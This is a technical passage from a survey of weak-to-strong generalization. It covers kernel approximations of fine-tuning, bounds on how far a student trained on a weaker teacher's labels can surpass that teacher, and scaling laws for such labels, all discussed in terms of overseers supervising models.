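GCV predicts the error of regression on the kernel, not the error of fine-tuning itself. Wei and colleagues measured how close that regression comes to real fine-tuning for four pretrained networks. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers on test images.

| Network and images | Regression on last-layer activations | Regression on the kernel | Fine-tuning all weights |
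|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 | 33.9 | 19.0 | 15.9 |
| ResNet-50 on the flowers | 9.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| ResNet-101 on the dishes | 33.7 | 21.3 | 15.3 |

The kernel approximates fine-tuning far better than the last layer does, but its error rate is still 1.2 to 1.6 times that of the fine-tuned network. Even a perfect forecast of the kernel's performance would therefore have overestimated the error of all four fine-tuned networks. GCV also doesn't predict the numbers in this table, since it estimates squared error. Wei and colleagues left classification accuracy and inputs that differ from the training data to future work.

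Weak labels create a worse problem, because GCV estimates the error on new inputs with labels from the same source. If the overfitted teacher from the first section, whose error is 1.95, labels 380 inputs for a minimum-norm student with the same 400 features, GCV would estimate the student's error at about 0.14. That is correct as a measure of the student's distance from the teacher, but the student's error against the truth is about 1.90. An overseer who took 0.14 as the error against the truth would deploy a model that does worse than always predicting zero.

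### Language models and the role of prompts

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) asked whether the same approach describes language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-parameter model pretrained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks. The tasks included classifying sentiment and news topics, detecting paraphrases, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The main experiments used 16 or 64 examples per class, with five random draws of the examples for each task.

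People usually fine-tune such a model by putting a new classifier on top, but they can instead use a prompt that turns the task into filling in a blank. To classify a film review, for example, they append "It was ___" and train the model to fill the blank with "great" or "terrible". On tasks where the kernel came within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning with a prompt, the two differed by as much as 16 points without one.

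A theorem by Malladi and colleagues explains why. It assumes that as pretrained networks get wider, they come ever closer to solving the prompted task before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then changes the weights very little, and both requirements of the kernel regime hold in the limit. A newly added classifier can't meet this assumption because it initially contains no information about the task.

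With prompts, the kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, meaning it reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's score. It stayed within 10% of fine-tuning at both training-set sizes on 10 tasks. Fine-tuning consistently showed kernel behaviour on 8. The last count matters most for theory, because a kernel can match fine-tuning's accuracy even when fine-tuning doesn't behave like a kernel. On news topics, for example, the kernel did well, but the learning rate that worked best for fine-tuning with Adam, the standard optimizer, took the network out of the linear range.

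The scores below are accuracies with 64 examples per class and plain gradient descent.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Subjective or objective sentence (Subj) | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| What type of question is this? (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues blame the failures on poorly designed prompts. The prompt for classifying question types was only a blank and a colon, and the SNLI prompt joined the two sentences with "Maybe", which produced ungrammatical text. This explanation is plausible but doesn't account for all the failures, and they call the sentence-inference tasks a deeper mystery. The kernel did poorly on SNLI, where the model was already well above chance before fine-tuning, but did well on two similar tasks where the model started near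 chance.

Malladi and colleagues also used a lenient test for kernel behaviour. A task passed if the linear formula, given the fine-tuned weights, recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and if the kernel's entries changed on average by less than twice their original size. They set these thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

### Larger models, adapters and long runs

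Much fine-tuning now uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the pretrained weights and train only a product of two thin matrices added to each chosen weight matrix. Malladi and colleagues proved that if ordinary fine-tuning by gradient descent is in the kernel regime, LoRA with high enough rank has nearly the same kernel. This is because LoRA's gradients at the start of training are random projections of the full gradients, and random projections roughly preserve the dot products that make up the kernel.

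Whether LoRA stays in that regime is less clear. Staying close to the pretrained weights helps, but it doesn't make a network linear. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to keep LoRA in the regime by penalising the distance from the starting weights. On SST-2, their strongest penalty reduced that distance from 2.5 to 0.29. The divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its linear counterpart fell only from 0.54 to 0.32, and accuracy dropped from 91.6% to 89.3%. Milder penalties raised accuracy slightly but left the divergence about the same.

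Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also tried to use the kernel to forecast fine-tuning results before training. They computed the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, with a small constant added to both, from 32 examples. Across four datasets, harder tasks tended to have higher ratios, though ranking tasks by difficulty falls well short of forecasting their error. On the largest dataset, the calculation took four minutes, while fine-tuning took nearly 13 hours. Within one task, the ratio was little help in choosing which layers to train. On IMDb film reviews, it ranged from about 10 to 5,899 across four choices of layers and weights, but accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%.

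In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernels of Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B during LoRA training on financial sentiment. The kernels changed in size but hardly in direction, with a cosine similarity to the starting kernel above 0.99. The researchers then used the kernel to pick general-purpose examples that should change a model in the same way as a small specialist dataset. Training with the selected examples raised average scores by 8.7 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, compared with less than 1 point from the specialist data alone.

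That is a practical success for the kernel in ranking examples, not in predicting errors. Even a cosine similarity of 0.99 allows each training step to deviate from the fixed-kernel prediction by up to 14% of the largest step that kernel could produce, according to the bound Wang and colleagues derive. These deviations could add up over a long run.

The sharpest contrast between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning comes from *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers applied the linear formula to the difference between base and fine-tuned weights in published models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, then compared the predicted next-word probabilities with those of the fine-tuned models. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check.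 For two models trained by supervised imitation of example text, it was 12.7 and 17.9, so the linear formula failed completely.

The small divergences would be more informative if compared with the distance between each tuned model and its base, because a model that has barely changed is easy to approximate. The large divergences leave little doubt that the approximation failed. They don't contradict the RoBERTa results, which came from at most a few hundred examples per task, because the two supervised runs made a much bigger change, turning base models into reasoning models. One of these runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on text from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger teacher, so the approximation failed in a case of learning from another model's outputs. The linear approximation also began to break down in reinforcement learning when Nguyen and colleagues extended a run on hard mathematics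 problems from 512 steps to 2,048.

The regime may also depend on decisions made before pretraining. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) solves a toy network in which the weight on each feature is a product of two trainable numbers. If those numbers are large when fine-tuning starts, fine-tuning leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, as in kernel regression. If they are small, it tends to lead to solutions that use few features. Starting pretraining with smaller weights in the earlier layer lets the network reuse its pretrained features and still refine them during fine-tuning. The same settings affected results in small image networks and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic. An overseer who receives a finished model therefore can't assume it will behave like RoBERTa, even on the same task.

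### Average errors and particular behaviours

Suppose we correctly forecast that a fine-tuned model will misjudge 2% of code changes. The model would be safe to use if its mistakes were spread evenly. But if changes to the login system make up 1% of the total, a model that misjudges all of them and 1% of the other changes would have about the same average error and be unsafe.

The averaging that makes the overall error predictable doesn't work for a single input. In the earlier example with 400 equally important features, 200 true labels and a noise variance of 0.1, nearly every draw of the training set gives an average squared error close to 0.60. But the error on individual inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.77, and more than half of its variance comes from which examples and label noise were in the training set.

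Unlike GCV, kernel regression can use the actual training set to predict the output on any chosen input. In principle, an overseer could use it to predict how fine-tuning will affect the model's answer on a particular login change. The overseer would have to think of that input, and the linear approximation would have to hold for it; accuracy on other inputs is not enough. None of these experiments tested predictions of specific, rare behaviours.

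In the long training run on hard mathematics problems, Nguyen and colleagues counted a problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in 128 attempts. As training went on, the overall share of solved problems fell. But the share rose steadily among problems the base model had never solved, while the model forgot how to do easier ones. Even an accurate forecast of the overall score would not have shown either change. Safety training can erode in the same way while a model improves at the task it is being fine-tuned for.

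## A limit on how far a student can surpass its teacher

A student can beat its teacher simply because the teacher was trained badly. In the first section, a teacher that had overfitted noisy labels had an error of 1.95, and a student trained on its outputs reached 1.48. Training the teacher better would have reduced the error far more. Medvedev and colleagues asked how much a student can gain when the teacher is trained perfectly and is limited only by its size.

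### A narrow teacher and a wide student

The teacher and student are both random-feature models, so training changes only their second-layer weights. The teacher has few units, but it trains on unlimited true labels without noise and finds the best weights its units allow. The student has far more units and trains on unlimited inputs labelled by the teacher. Its second-layer weights start at zero and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Training to the end would make the student reproduce the teacher, so any gain has to come from stopping early.

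How much is there to gain? Let L be the teacher's error, on the scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. Because the teacher is the best fit its units allow, its output equals

(1 − L) × truth + a part uncorrelated with the truth.

The signal that the teacher misses contributes L² to its squared error L. The other L − L² comes from spurious patterns, which are uncorrelated with the true signal. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the missing signal accounts for 0.01 and the spurious patterns for 0.09. A student that copied the teacher's signal but none of its spurious patterns would have an error of 0.01, a tenth of the teacher's.

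The spurious patterns arise because the teacher has too few units. When a few ReLU units combine to fit a linear target, the nonlinear parts of their outputs don't cancel. With more units, these parts would average out.

Early stopping filters these patterns because gradient descent learns high-variance directions first. By training time *t*, the student has copied a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of the teacher's output along a direction with variance λ. At *t* = 5, that is 99% for a direction with variance 1 and 5% for one with variance 0.01. Squared error scales with the square of this fraction, so the student has picked up only about 0.25% of the teacher's squared error along the second direction. In a wide ReLU network, the highest-variance directions are simple functions of the input, such as linear ones, and the curved remainders are spread over very many low-variance directions. If the target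 is simple, then for part of training the student has learned nearly all the signal and hardly any of the spurious patterns.

### Where the limit comes from

Stopping early can only shrink what the teacher supplies, and this restricts the student more than one might expect. Medvedev and colleagues call a predictor shrinkage-optimal if multiplying its outputs by a factor between 0 and 1 never brings them closer to their target. The teacher is shrinkage-optimal with respect to the truth, and the student with respect to the teacher. From these two facts they prove

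student's error ≥ (√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))² / 4.

The proof uses school geometry. Each predictor is a point in space, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their predictions. The zero predictor is the origin, and the truth is at distance 1 from it.

1. The teacher is the closest point to the truth that its features can reach, so the line from the teacher to the truth is at right angles to the line from the origin to the teacher. By Pythagoras, the teacher's squared distance from the origin is 1 − L.
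2. Along every principal direction, the student's coordinate is somewhere between zero and the teacher's. The student therefore lies inside the ball whose diameter runs from the origin to the teacher. The ball's radius is √(1 − L)/2.
3. The squared distance from the truth to the centre of this ball is 1 − (1 − L) + (1 − L)/4, or (1 + 3L)/4.
4. The student can't be closer to the truth than the nearest point of the ball. That distance is √(1 + 3L)/2 − √(1 − L)/2, and squaring it gives the limit.

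The argument works for any student features, including pretrained ones, and doesn't require random features or ReLU. It covers both early stopping and ridge regression, since a ridge penalty also shrinks each coordinate towards zero. The limit is always between 75% and 100% of L².

Medvedev and colleagues give a weaker limit for bootstrapping through a chain of ever larger students. No student in the chain can be further from the origin than its predecessor, so the last is at a distance of at most √(1 − L). Since the truth is at distance 1, the final error is at least (1 − √(1 − L))², or about L²/4 when L is small.

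The PGR column below assumes that a student trained on true labels would make no errors.

| Teacher's error | Lowest error for one student | Highest PGR for one student | Lowest error for a chain of any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.91 | 0.003 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.47 |

A poor teacher's student will also be poor, even though a good teacher's student can be ten times better than the teacher. This rules out an analogue of boosting, a classical technique that combines many classifiers, each slightly better than chance, into an accurate one. Boosting uses true labels, which the student here doesn't have.

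The limit can fail if the teacher is not shrinkage-optimal. Suppose a teacher's output is always twice the truth. Its error is 1, but a student that stops halfway to copying it outputs the truth and has an error of 0. The overfitted teacher from the first section is a less extreme case, since shrinking its outputs would also have reduced its error.

### How close students come to it

Medvedev and colleagues simulated ReLU networks with 32 inputs, using a student with 16,384 units and teachers with 16 to 256 units. The student's error was roughly proportional to the teacher's error raised to the power 1.85. At that rate, if the teacher's error were ten times smaller, the student's would be about seventy times smaller. The exponent was 1.55 with 16 inputs and 1.90 with 64. In networks with linear units, it was 2.03. An exponent slightly above 2 doesn't violate the limit, because the limit applies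 to each student's error, not to the slope of a line fitted over a limited range.

The result proved for ReLU networks was weaker, with an exponent of 1.49 for a fixed number of inputs and increasingly wide teachers. It left open whether the true exponent is 2 or lower.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes this question using the deterministic equivalents from the first section. It keeps the same two-stage training and makes the student infinitely wide. Let λᵢ be the variance of the student's features along direction *i*, Eᵢ the share of the target along it, and *m* the number of units in the teacher. The paper's formulas, slightly rearranged, are as follows.

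1. Find the number ν that solves m = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + ν). This is the first step of the earlier recipe, with units in place of examples.
2. Compute sᵢ = λᵢ / (λᵢ + ν), the share of direction *i* that the teacher learns. The teacher's error is Σᵢ Eᵢ(1 − sᵢ).
3. Compute aᵢ = 1 − e^(−λᵢt), the share of the teacher's output along direction *i* that the student has copied by time *t*.
4. The missing signal (squared bias) is Σᵢ Eᵢ(1 − aᵢsᵢ)². It falls as training goes on.
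5. The copied errors (variance) are Σᵢ Eᵢsᵢ(1 − sᵢ) times a weighted average of aᵢ², with weights sᵢ(1 − sᵢ). They rise as training goes on.
6. The student's error is the sum of the two.

The weight sᵢ(1 − sᵢ) is largest for directions that the teacher half learns, at the edge of its capacity. Most spurious patterns are usually near or beyond that edge, because so many directions are there.

Here is a small example. Let there be 10 directions of variance 1, which contain the whole target, and 10,000 directions of variance 0.001. A teacher with 50 units has an error of 0.192. (Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

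| Training time | Missing signal | Copied errors | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.239 | 0.002 | 0.242 |
| 10 | 0.037 | 0.006 | 0.042 |
| 100 | 0.037 | 0.007 | 0.044 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0.102 |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.155 | 0.192 |

At its best the student has less than a quarter of the teacher's error, and stopping training at 10 or at 100 makes little difference. By 10,000 the student is no better than the teacher.

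Most of the student's remaining error at time 10 comes from its predictions being too small. They are about 81% of the right size because the teacher's were. An overseer with enough true labels to estimate this ratio could scale the predictions back up, which would cut the error from 0.042 to about 0.009. That is below the limit of 0.032 for this teacher, which doesn't apply to the corrected predictions because they are no longer a shrunken version of the teacher's. Rescaling works this well only because the teacher learned every part of this target to the same degree.

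### When the gain is quadratic

In the formulas, the student's error is never below L², the square of the teacher's error, whatever the target, the features or the stopping time. Oliveira and Paquette show that ReLU networks can achieve an error of this order. Their inputs lie on a sphere in *d* dimensions. Functions on the sphere split into components by degree, where linear functions have degree 1, squares and products of two coordinates give degree 2, and so on. If the target has a single degree *k* and the teacher has d^α units, with α greater than *k*, the teacher's error shrinks like d^(k − α), and the error of a student stopped at the right time shrinks like the square of that. For a degree-2 target and a teacher with d³ units, the teacher's error is proportional to 1/d and the student's to 1/d².

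Medvedev and colleagues' bound shows an improvement only when the teacher has more than about d^(2k) units, whereas the new formulas show one when it has more than d^k. With 100 inputs (d = 100) and a degree-2 target (k = 2), this lowers the threshold from 100 million units to 10,000, ignoring constants.

The older theorem's one advantage is that it holds for actual random networks. The new result assumes a strong form of Gaussian equivalence, in which the ratio of the real error to the predicted error approaches 1 even as both errors shrink to zero. Oliveira and Paquette do not prove this for the two-stage problem, though their formulas closely match simulations with 8, 16 and 28 inputs and d³ teacher units.

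They also work out what happens when training stops at the wrong time. A ReLU student learns degree 2, then 4, then 6, and each stage takes about d² times as long as the one before. It skips degrees 3 and 5 because ReLU has no components of odd degree above 1. For a degree-2 target, a very wide teacher with d⁷ units has an error proportional to d⁻⁵.

- A student that stops before degree 2 has learned almost none of the target, and its error stays near 1.
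- Stopping after degree 2 or degree 4 gives an error proportional to d⁻¹⁰, the full quadratic gain.
- After degree 6 the error is proportional to d⁻⁷, because the student has begun to copy the teacher's spurious patterns.
- From degree 8 onwards it is proportional to d⁻⁵, like the teacher's.

### Targets with a part the teacher can't learn

Real tasks rarely have a single level of difficulty, so Oliveira and Paquette tried targets that are mostly degree 2 with a small degree-4 part.

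In the first example, the teacher has d³ units, which is enough to learn the degree-2 part of the target but not the degree-4 part. The degree-4 part makes up a share of the target proportional to 1/d, and the teacher's error is also proportional to 1/d, so it is small when d is large. The best possible student has an error of the same order, so it improves on the teacher by at most a constant factor, however many inputs are added. Early stopping removes the teacher's spurious patterns, but the student still misses the degree-4 part because the teacher's labels contain almost no information about it.

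In the second example, the teacher has d⁵ units and can learn both parts, and the degree-4 part is much smaller, proportional to d⁻⁵. By the time the student has learned the degree-4 part of the signal, it has also copied the teacher's spurious degree-4 patterns. As a result, the student's best error is proportional to the teacher's error raised to the power 5/3 instead of 2. This is still a large gain. Some gain of this kind is guaranteed whenever the teacher is wide enough to learn every part of the target and training stops between the target's highest degree and the limit of the teacher's capacity.

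The obstacle in the first example also arises outside random-feature models. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies linear regression by stochastic gradient descent, with a teacher whose errors come from limited data instead of limited width. It proves that if the teacher's features lack some part of the target that the student's features could represent, the student falls short of one trained on true labels by the squared size of that part, even with infinitely many weak labels. Missing features are a more worrying weakness in an overseer than occasional errors. A student can correct for code reviewers who sometimes misjudge a subtle bug, but if the reviewers don't know about timing attacks, their labels carry no information about such attacks, and a low average error won't reveal the gap.

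### Early stopping in deep networks

Medvedev and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data, as did Oliveira and Paquette, so the comparison with deep networks has to rely on other people's work.

The student's performance does rise and then fall there, for example in Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiments. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that strong language models overfit their teachers' wrong labels on mathematics problems. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses convolutional networks that change their features during training, and finds that stopping early improves the student there too when data are abundant.

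A peak in performance doesn't prove that the spectral mechanism caused it, since performance can rise and then fall for other reasons. Wu and colleagues come closest to examining the mechanism directly. They used photographs of faces labelled with ages, took a small pretrained image network (ResNet-18) as the teacher and a CLIP vision model as the student, and trained linear heads on frozen features. During training on the teacher's labels, the student's weights stayed concentrated in a small number of its leading directions. That fits the first half of the mechanism, that the signal lies in high-variance directions. It doesn't show the second half, that the teacher's errors lie mostly in low-variance ones. An overseer could check this by projecting the teacher's errors onto the student's principal directions, though doing so needs true labels on a sample of inputs.

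Choosing the stopping time is harder in practice than in the worked example, which had a thousandfold gap between the two groups of variances, or in the sphere model, where each stage takes d² times as long as the last. Pretrained features have no such gap if their variances fall off smoothly, and Wu and colleagues fitted power laws to the 500 largest variances in each of four pretrained vision networks. With a smooth spectrum, the student starts copying errors before it has finished learning the signal.

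Weak labels can't be used to decide when to stop training either. In the random-feature model, the student gets steadily closer to the teacher throughout training, so its error on held-out weak labels keeps falling. Burns and colleagues did get some benefit from stopping based on weak labels, but their students trained on finite datasets, where they can also overfit to individual examples, which raises the error on held-out weak labels.

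### Students outside the limit

The limit is difficult to test on published results because it applies to squared error, while most experiments measure accuracy. If the correct values are +1 or −1, a student that always outputs one-tenth of the correct value has a squared error of 0.81 but gets every sign right. The limit is therefore consistent with Wu and Sahai's classification result, in which the teacher is close to random guessing and the student is close to perfect. Teachers that give only hard labels also don't meet the limit's conditions. If a teacher labels each example +1 or −1 and gets 40% wrong, its squared error is 1.6, and scaling down its outputs would reduce that error.

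A larger exemption covers students whose fine-tuning starts from a pretrained output layer. The proof places the student between the origin and the teacher because the student's output weights begin at zero. This describes a new linear head on a frozen network, as in Yao and colleagues' experiments, even if the features come from pretraining. But overseers care most about the exempt students, such as a chat model that can already answer questions before anyone fine-tunes it on weak labels.

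A student that starts from a pretrained model instead of from zero may have no lower limit on its error. With fixed features, the student at time *t* is a mixture of the pretrained model and the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher fastest along the high-variance directions. It therefore lies in the ball whose diameter runs from the pretrained model to the teacher. If the two models' errors are uncorrelated, or tend to have opposite signs, the truth is also inside that ball and the lower limit disappears. Suppose the pretrained model has an error of 0.1 and the teacher 0.5, with uncorrelated errors. A student that moves one-sixth of the way towards the teacher in every direction has an error of 0.083, lower than either model's. A student starting from zero with the same teacher could never get below 0.19.

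Most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning began, and further training on weak labels reduces it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues' student owed nearly all of its lead over its teacher to what it could do before fine-tuning. Yao and colleagues ran a nonlinear simulation in which they varied how closely the student's starting direction aligned with the true one, to represent better or worse pretraining. With an alignment of 0.1 (1 would be perfect), the student never beat the teacher. With 0.7 or more, it quickly did, but its error then slowly rose back towards the teacher's as training continued towards 2,000 steps.

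## Whether weak labels can beat true labels and improve scaling

Ildiz and colleagues proved that if a minimum-norm student has more features than examples, and the features don't all have the same variance, some other set of labels gives it a lower error than the true ones. An overseer who pays for true labels therefore may not get a better student than a weak model's labels would train, and training on true labels may not be the ceiling that the performance gap recovered assumes.

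### Labels that allow for the student's shrinkage

In the notation of the one-stage error formula, a minimum-norm student trained on labels from a teacher with weight bᵢ along direction *i* learns a weight that averages only (1 − ζᵢ)bᵢ. An obvious way to correct this shrinkage is to give the teacher the larger weight βᵢ/(1 − ζᵢ), so that the student's weight averages the true value βᵢ.

This works badly for directions that the student hardly learns. The part of the teacher's signal that the student misses acts as noise in its training labels, and exaggeration makes that part larger. Direction *i* therefore contributes two terms to the student's error:

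λᵢ × [ ((1 − ζᵢ)bᵢ − βᵢ)² + (Ω/(1 − Ω)) ζᵢ²bᵢ² ]

The first is the error left after shrinkage and the second is the added noise. (Random noise in the labels adds a constant that doesn't depend on the teacher.) Setting the derivative to zero gives the ideal teacher's weights:

bᵢ/βᵢ = (1 − ζᵢ) / [ (1 − ζᵢ)² + (Ω/(1 − Ω)) ζᵢ² ]

This ratio is above 1 when the student learns more than a share Ω of the direction, and below 1 when it learns less. The ideal teacher therefore amplifies strong directions and shrinks weak ones. The ratio depends only on the covariance spectrum and the number of examples. If all the variances are equal, the student learns a share Ω of every direction, so the ratio is 1 and the true labels are best. The true labels are also best when there are more examples than features, because the student then has no shrinkage to correct.

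Suppose the variances fall off as i^(−2), the student has 200 examples, and there are far more features than examples. The first step of the error recipe gives τ ≈ (π/400)², or about 1/127², and Ω is about 1/2. The ratio then simplifies to (1 + v)/(1 + v²), where v = (i/127)². This table gives each weight as a multiple of the correct weight.

| Direction | Student's average weight, true labels | Ideal teacher's weight | Student's average weight, ideal teacher |
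|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| 82 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| 127 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 198 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The ideal teacher amplifies roughly the first 127 directions, with a peak of 21% around direction 82. It barely amplifies the very strongest directions because the student learns them anyway.

Ildiz and colleagues also considered a cruder teacher, which has the correct weight in some directions and ignores the rest. If the teacher keeps direction *i*, that direction adds λᵢβᵢ²ζᵢ²/(1 − Ω) to the student's error. If the teacher drops it, the student misses all the signal there, which adds λᵢβᵢ². Dropping is better when ζᵢ² exceeds 1 − Ω. In the example, this means dropping everything beyond about direction 198. At direction 400, true labels add 1.65 times as much error as leaving the signal out.

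The size of the benefit also depends on the target. Ildiz and colleagues' plots use one whose signal λᵢβᵢ² falls off as i^(−1.5). With noise-free labels and the null error scaled to 1, the formula gives the student an error of 0.113 from true labels, 0.072 from the keep-or-drop teacher and 0.070 from the ideal one. Matching the ideal teacher's result with true labels would take about 2.6 times as many labels, and the keep-or-drop teacher provides most of that benefit. The theorem behind the formula assumes that the variances stay within fixed bounds as features are added. A power law violates this assumption, so the support for using the formula here comes from simulations, which matched it closely with 500 features.

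The student does better with the keep-or-drop teacher's labels than with true labels, but it still does worse than the teacher, which has the exact weights of 198 features and an error of only 0.054. The student can't match the teacher because its error is the error in the kept directions plus the signal in the dropped ones, and the dropped signal is the teacher's entire error. This makes the result a poor example of weak-to-strong generalization, even though the teacher has fewer features than the student.

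Building the ideal teacher requires already knowing the correct weights, but the keep-or-drop result might still be useful in practice. For example, a few hundred examples may be too few for a student to learn the faint signs of dangerous code. In that case, labels based only on the obvious signs might train it better than perfectly accurate labels.

### A test on photographs

Ildiz and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The teachers were three small convolutional networks with about 28,000, 58,000 and 127,000 parameters. The student was a much larger pretrained network, ResNet-50, which they fine-tuned on each teacher's predictions and, for comparison, on the true labels. All three students beat their teachers, but none beat the ResNet-50 trained on true labels.

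The paper's explanation is that the small networks didn't select features the way the theory requires. An ideal teacher would be accurate along the student's strong directions and output nothing along its weak ones, but nothing in a small convolutional network's training pushes it towards this. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because Ildiz and colleagues didn't measure the teachers' outputs along ResNet-50's principal directions.

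Ildiz and colleagues' theorem is enough to predict the result when only a linear head is trained. The theorem rules out any improvement on true labels when there are far more examples than features, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images while ResNet-50's last layer has 2,048 features. The result is harder to predict when the whole network is fine-tuned. There are then more than 20 million gradient features, so the theorem no longer applies. A forecast would need the spectrum of the network's kernel and the teachers' errors along the kernel's eigenvectors, which can't be measured without true labels.

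The theory doesn't explain the other half of the result, that the students beat their teachers, because a keep-or-drop teacher always outperforms its student. A reader of Burns and colleagues' paper would have guessed both halves without any formula, since most of the students in that paper also scored between the teacher and the ceiling. The two-stage theory also assumes fresh inputs, but the students here trained on the same images as their teachers. A network's predictions are usually more accurate on images it has trained on, so the labels were probably more accurate than the teachers were on test images.

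### Why better labels leave the exponent alone

Reducing the error by a constant factor is useful, but a forecaster cares more about how quickly the error falls as data accumulates. In a scaling law, the error is proportional to n^(−γ), where *n* is the number of examples and γ is the exponent. With γ = 1/2, a hundred times as many examples cut the error to a tenth.

In the worked example, all three errors fall as n^(−1/2). The ideal teacher's labels reduce the error by 38% whether the student has 200 examples or two million. The scaling doesn't improve because a student with *n* examples cannot learn many more than *n* directions, whatever the labels. The student therefore misses most of the signal beyond direction *n*, which adds up to about 2/√n.

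Ildiz and colleagues prove this in general for power laws. If the variances fall off as i^(−α) and the signal as i^(−s), the exponent is the smaller of s − 1 and 2α, both for true labels and for the best possible teacher. The proof assumes that the noise in the labels shrinks at least as fast as the error. If the noise stayed constant, the error from fitting it would dominate the total error.

### What a penalty changes

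In practice, label noise is usually constant, and a student doesn't have to fit every label exactly. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows for both. The teacher trains on *n* noisy true labels, and the student trains on fresh inputs that the teacher labels. Both are random-feature models whose widths and ridge penalties can grow or shrink with *n*. The paper also compares the student's scaling exponent with the teacher's, instead of comparing weak labels with true ones.

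Suppose the variances and target are again i^(−2) and i^(−1.5), and the teacher is very wide, with a penalty so small that it nearly interpolates its labels. The fitted noise then keeps adding about σ² to the teacher's error, so the teacher's exponent is 0. Suppose the student is also wide and is trained on *n* weak labels with penalty *r*.

1. The student learns the directions whose variance is above about *r*. If there are *K* of them, *r* is about K^(−2).
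2. It misses the signal beyond direction *K*, which is proportional to K^(−1/2).
3. It copies the teacher's fitted noise in the first *K* directions. Each contains about σ²/n, so the total is about Kσ²/n.
4. The two errors shrink at the same rate when *K* grows as n^(2/3). Both are then proportional to n^(−1/3).

With a thousand times as many labels at both stages, the student's error falls to a tenth of its previous value, while the teacher's stays the same. The student improves less if the penalty is too weak. For example, if *K* grows as n^(5/6), the student copies more noise and its error falls only as n^(−1/6).

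Wu and colleagues' theorem also gives the exponents for the other combinations of teacher and student.

| Teacher | Teacher's exponent | Student that interpolates | Student with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolates its labels | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Has the best penalty | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The student's exponent beats the teacher's in only one cell, where the teacher is badly tuned and the student isn't. An interpolating student gains nothing from an interpolating teacher because it has to fit the teacher's noise in directions it can't learn, and a fixed fraction of that noise becomes error. If the teacher already has the best penalty, no student improves on its exponent. An exponent of 1/3 is also the best any method can guarantee for targets of this kind from *n* noisy labels.

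In the table, an interpolating model trained directly on *n* noisy true labels is the first teacher, which has an exponent of 0. The same model trained on a well-tuned teacher's labels has an exponent of 1/3, because that teacher has averaged away most of the noise. So weak labels can improve scaling over true labels for a student that interpolates. Ildiz and colleagues' theorem excludes this case because it assumes the teacher's labels have the same random noise as the true ones. But training on the true labels with a good penalty also gives an exponent of 1/3, without a teacher.

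The two theorems are therefore consistent, though their abstracts can seem to conflict. Teacher labels never give a better exponent than the best direct training on true labels. They can only make up for a poor choice of penalty or width at one of the two stages.

Wu and colleagues found a second regime, in which a student has a better exponent than its teacher even when the teacher was trained on noise-free labels. Here the teacher's errors come from having too few units, and the student must be wider. For a smoother target, with signal falling as i^(−5), a teacher with n^0.4 units learns roughly n^0.3 directions, and its error falls as n^(−0.7). A student with *n* units, *n* weak labels and a penalty that limits it to n^0.25 directions has an error that falls as n^(−0.85). This gain resembles the one from early stopping, except that a penalty does the filtering.

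Simulations with 20,000 features agree with these rates. In one, the teacher's error stayed flat while a well-tuned student's fell at the best possible rate. In another, with a well-tuned teacher, no student improved the rate. The student's error formula also matched random-feature students trained on MNIST digits, after Wu and colleagues estimated the spectrum and the target from a large dataset. That experiment tested the formula at particular sizes but did not test the exponents. The proof guarantees the formula only up to an additive error, which can exceed the student's error when that is small, so some of the exponents are proven for the formula but not for the student's actual error.

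### Correcting a badly tuned teacher

For a single labelling project, the size of the improvement matters more than the exponent, which describes what happens over many orders of magnitude. Moniri and Hassani give exact formulas for this size in ridge regression with equal variances. They show, as noted in the first section, that a student can't beat a teacher whose penalty is at or above its best value. If the teacher's penalty is too small, the outcome depends on how many inputs the student has.

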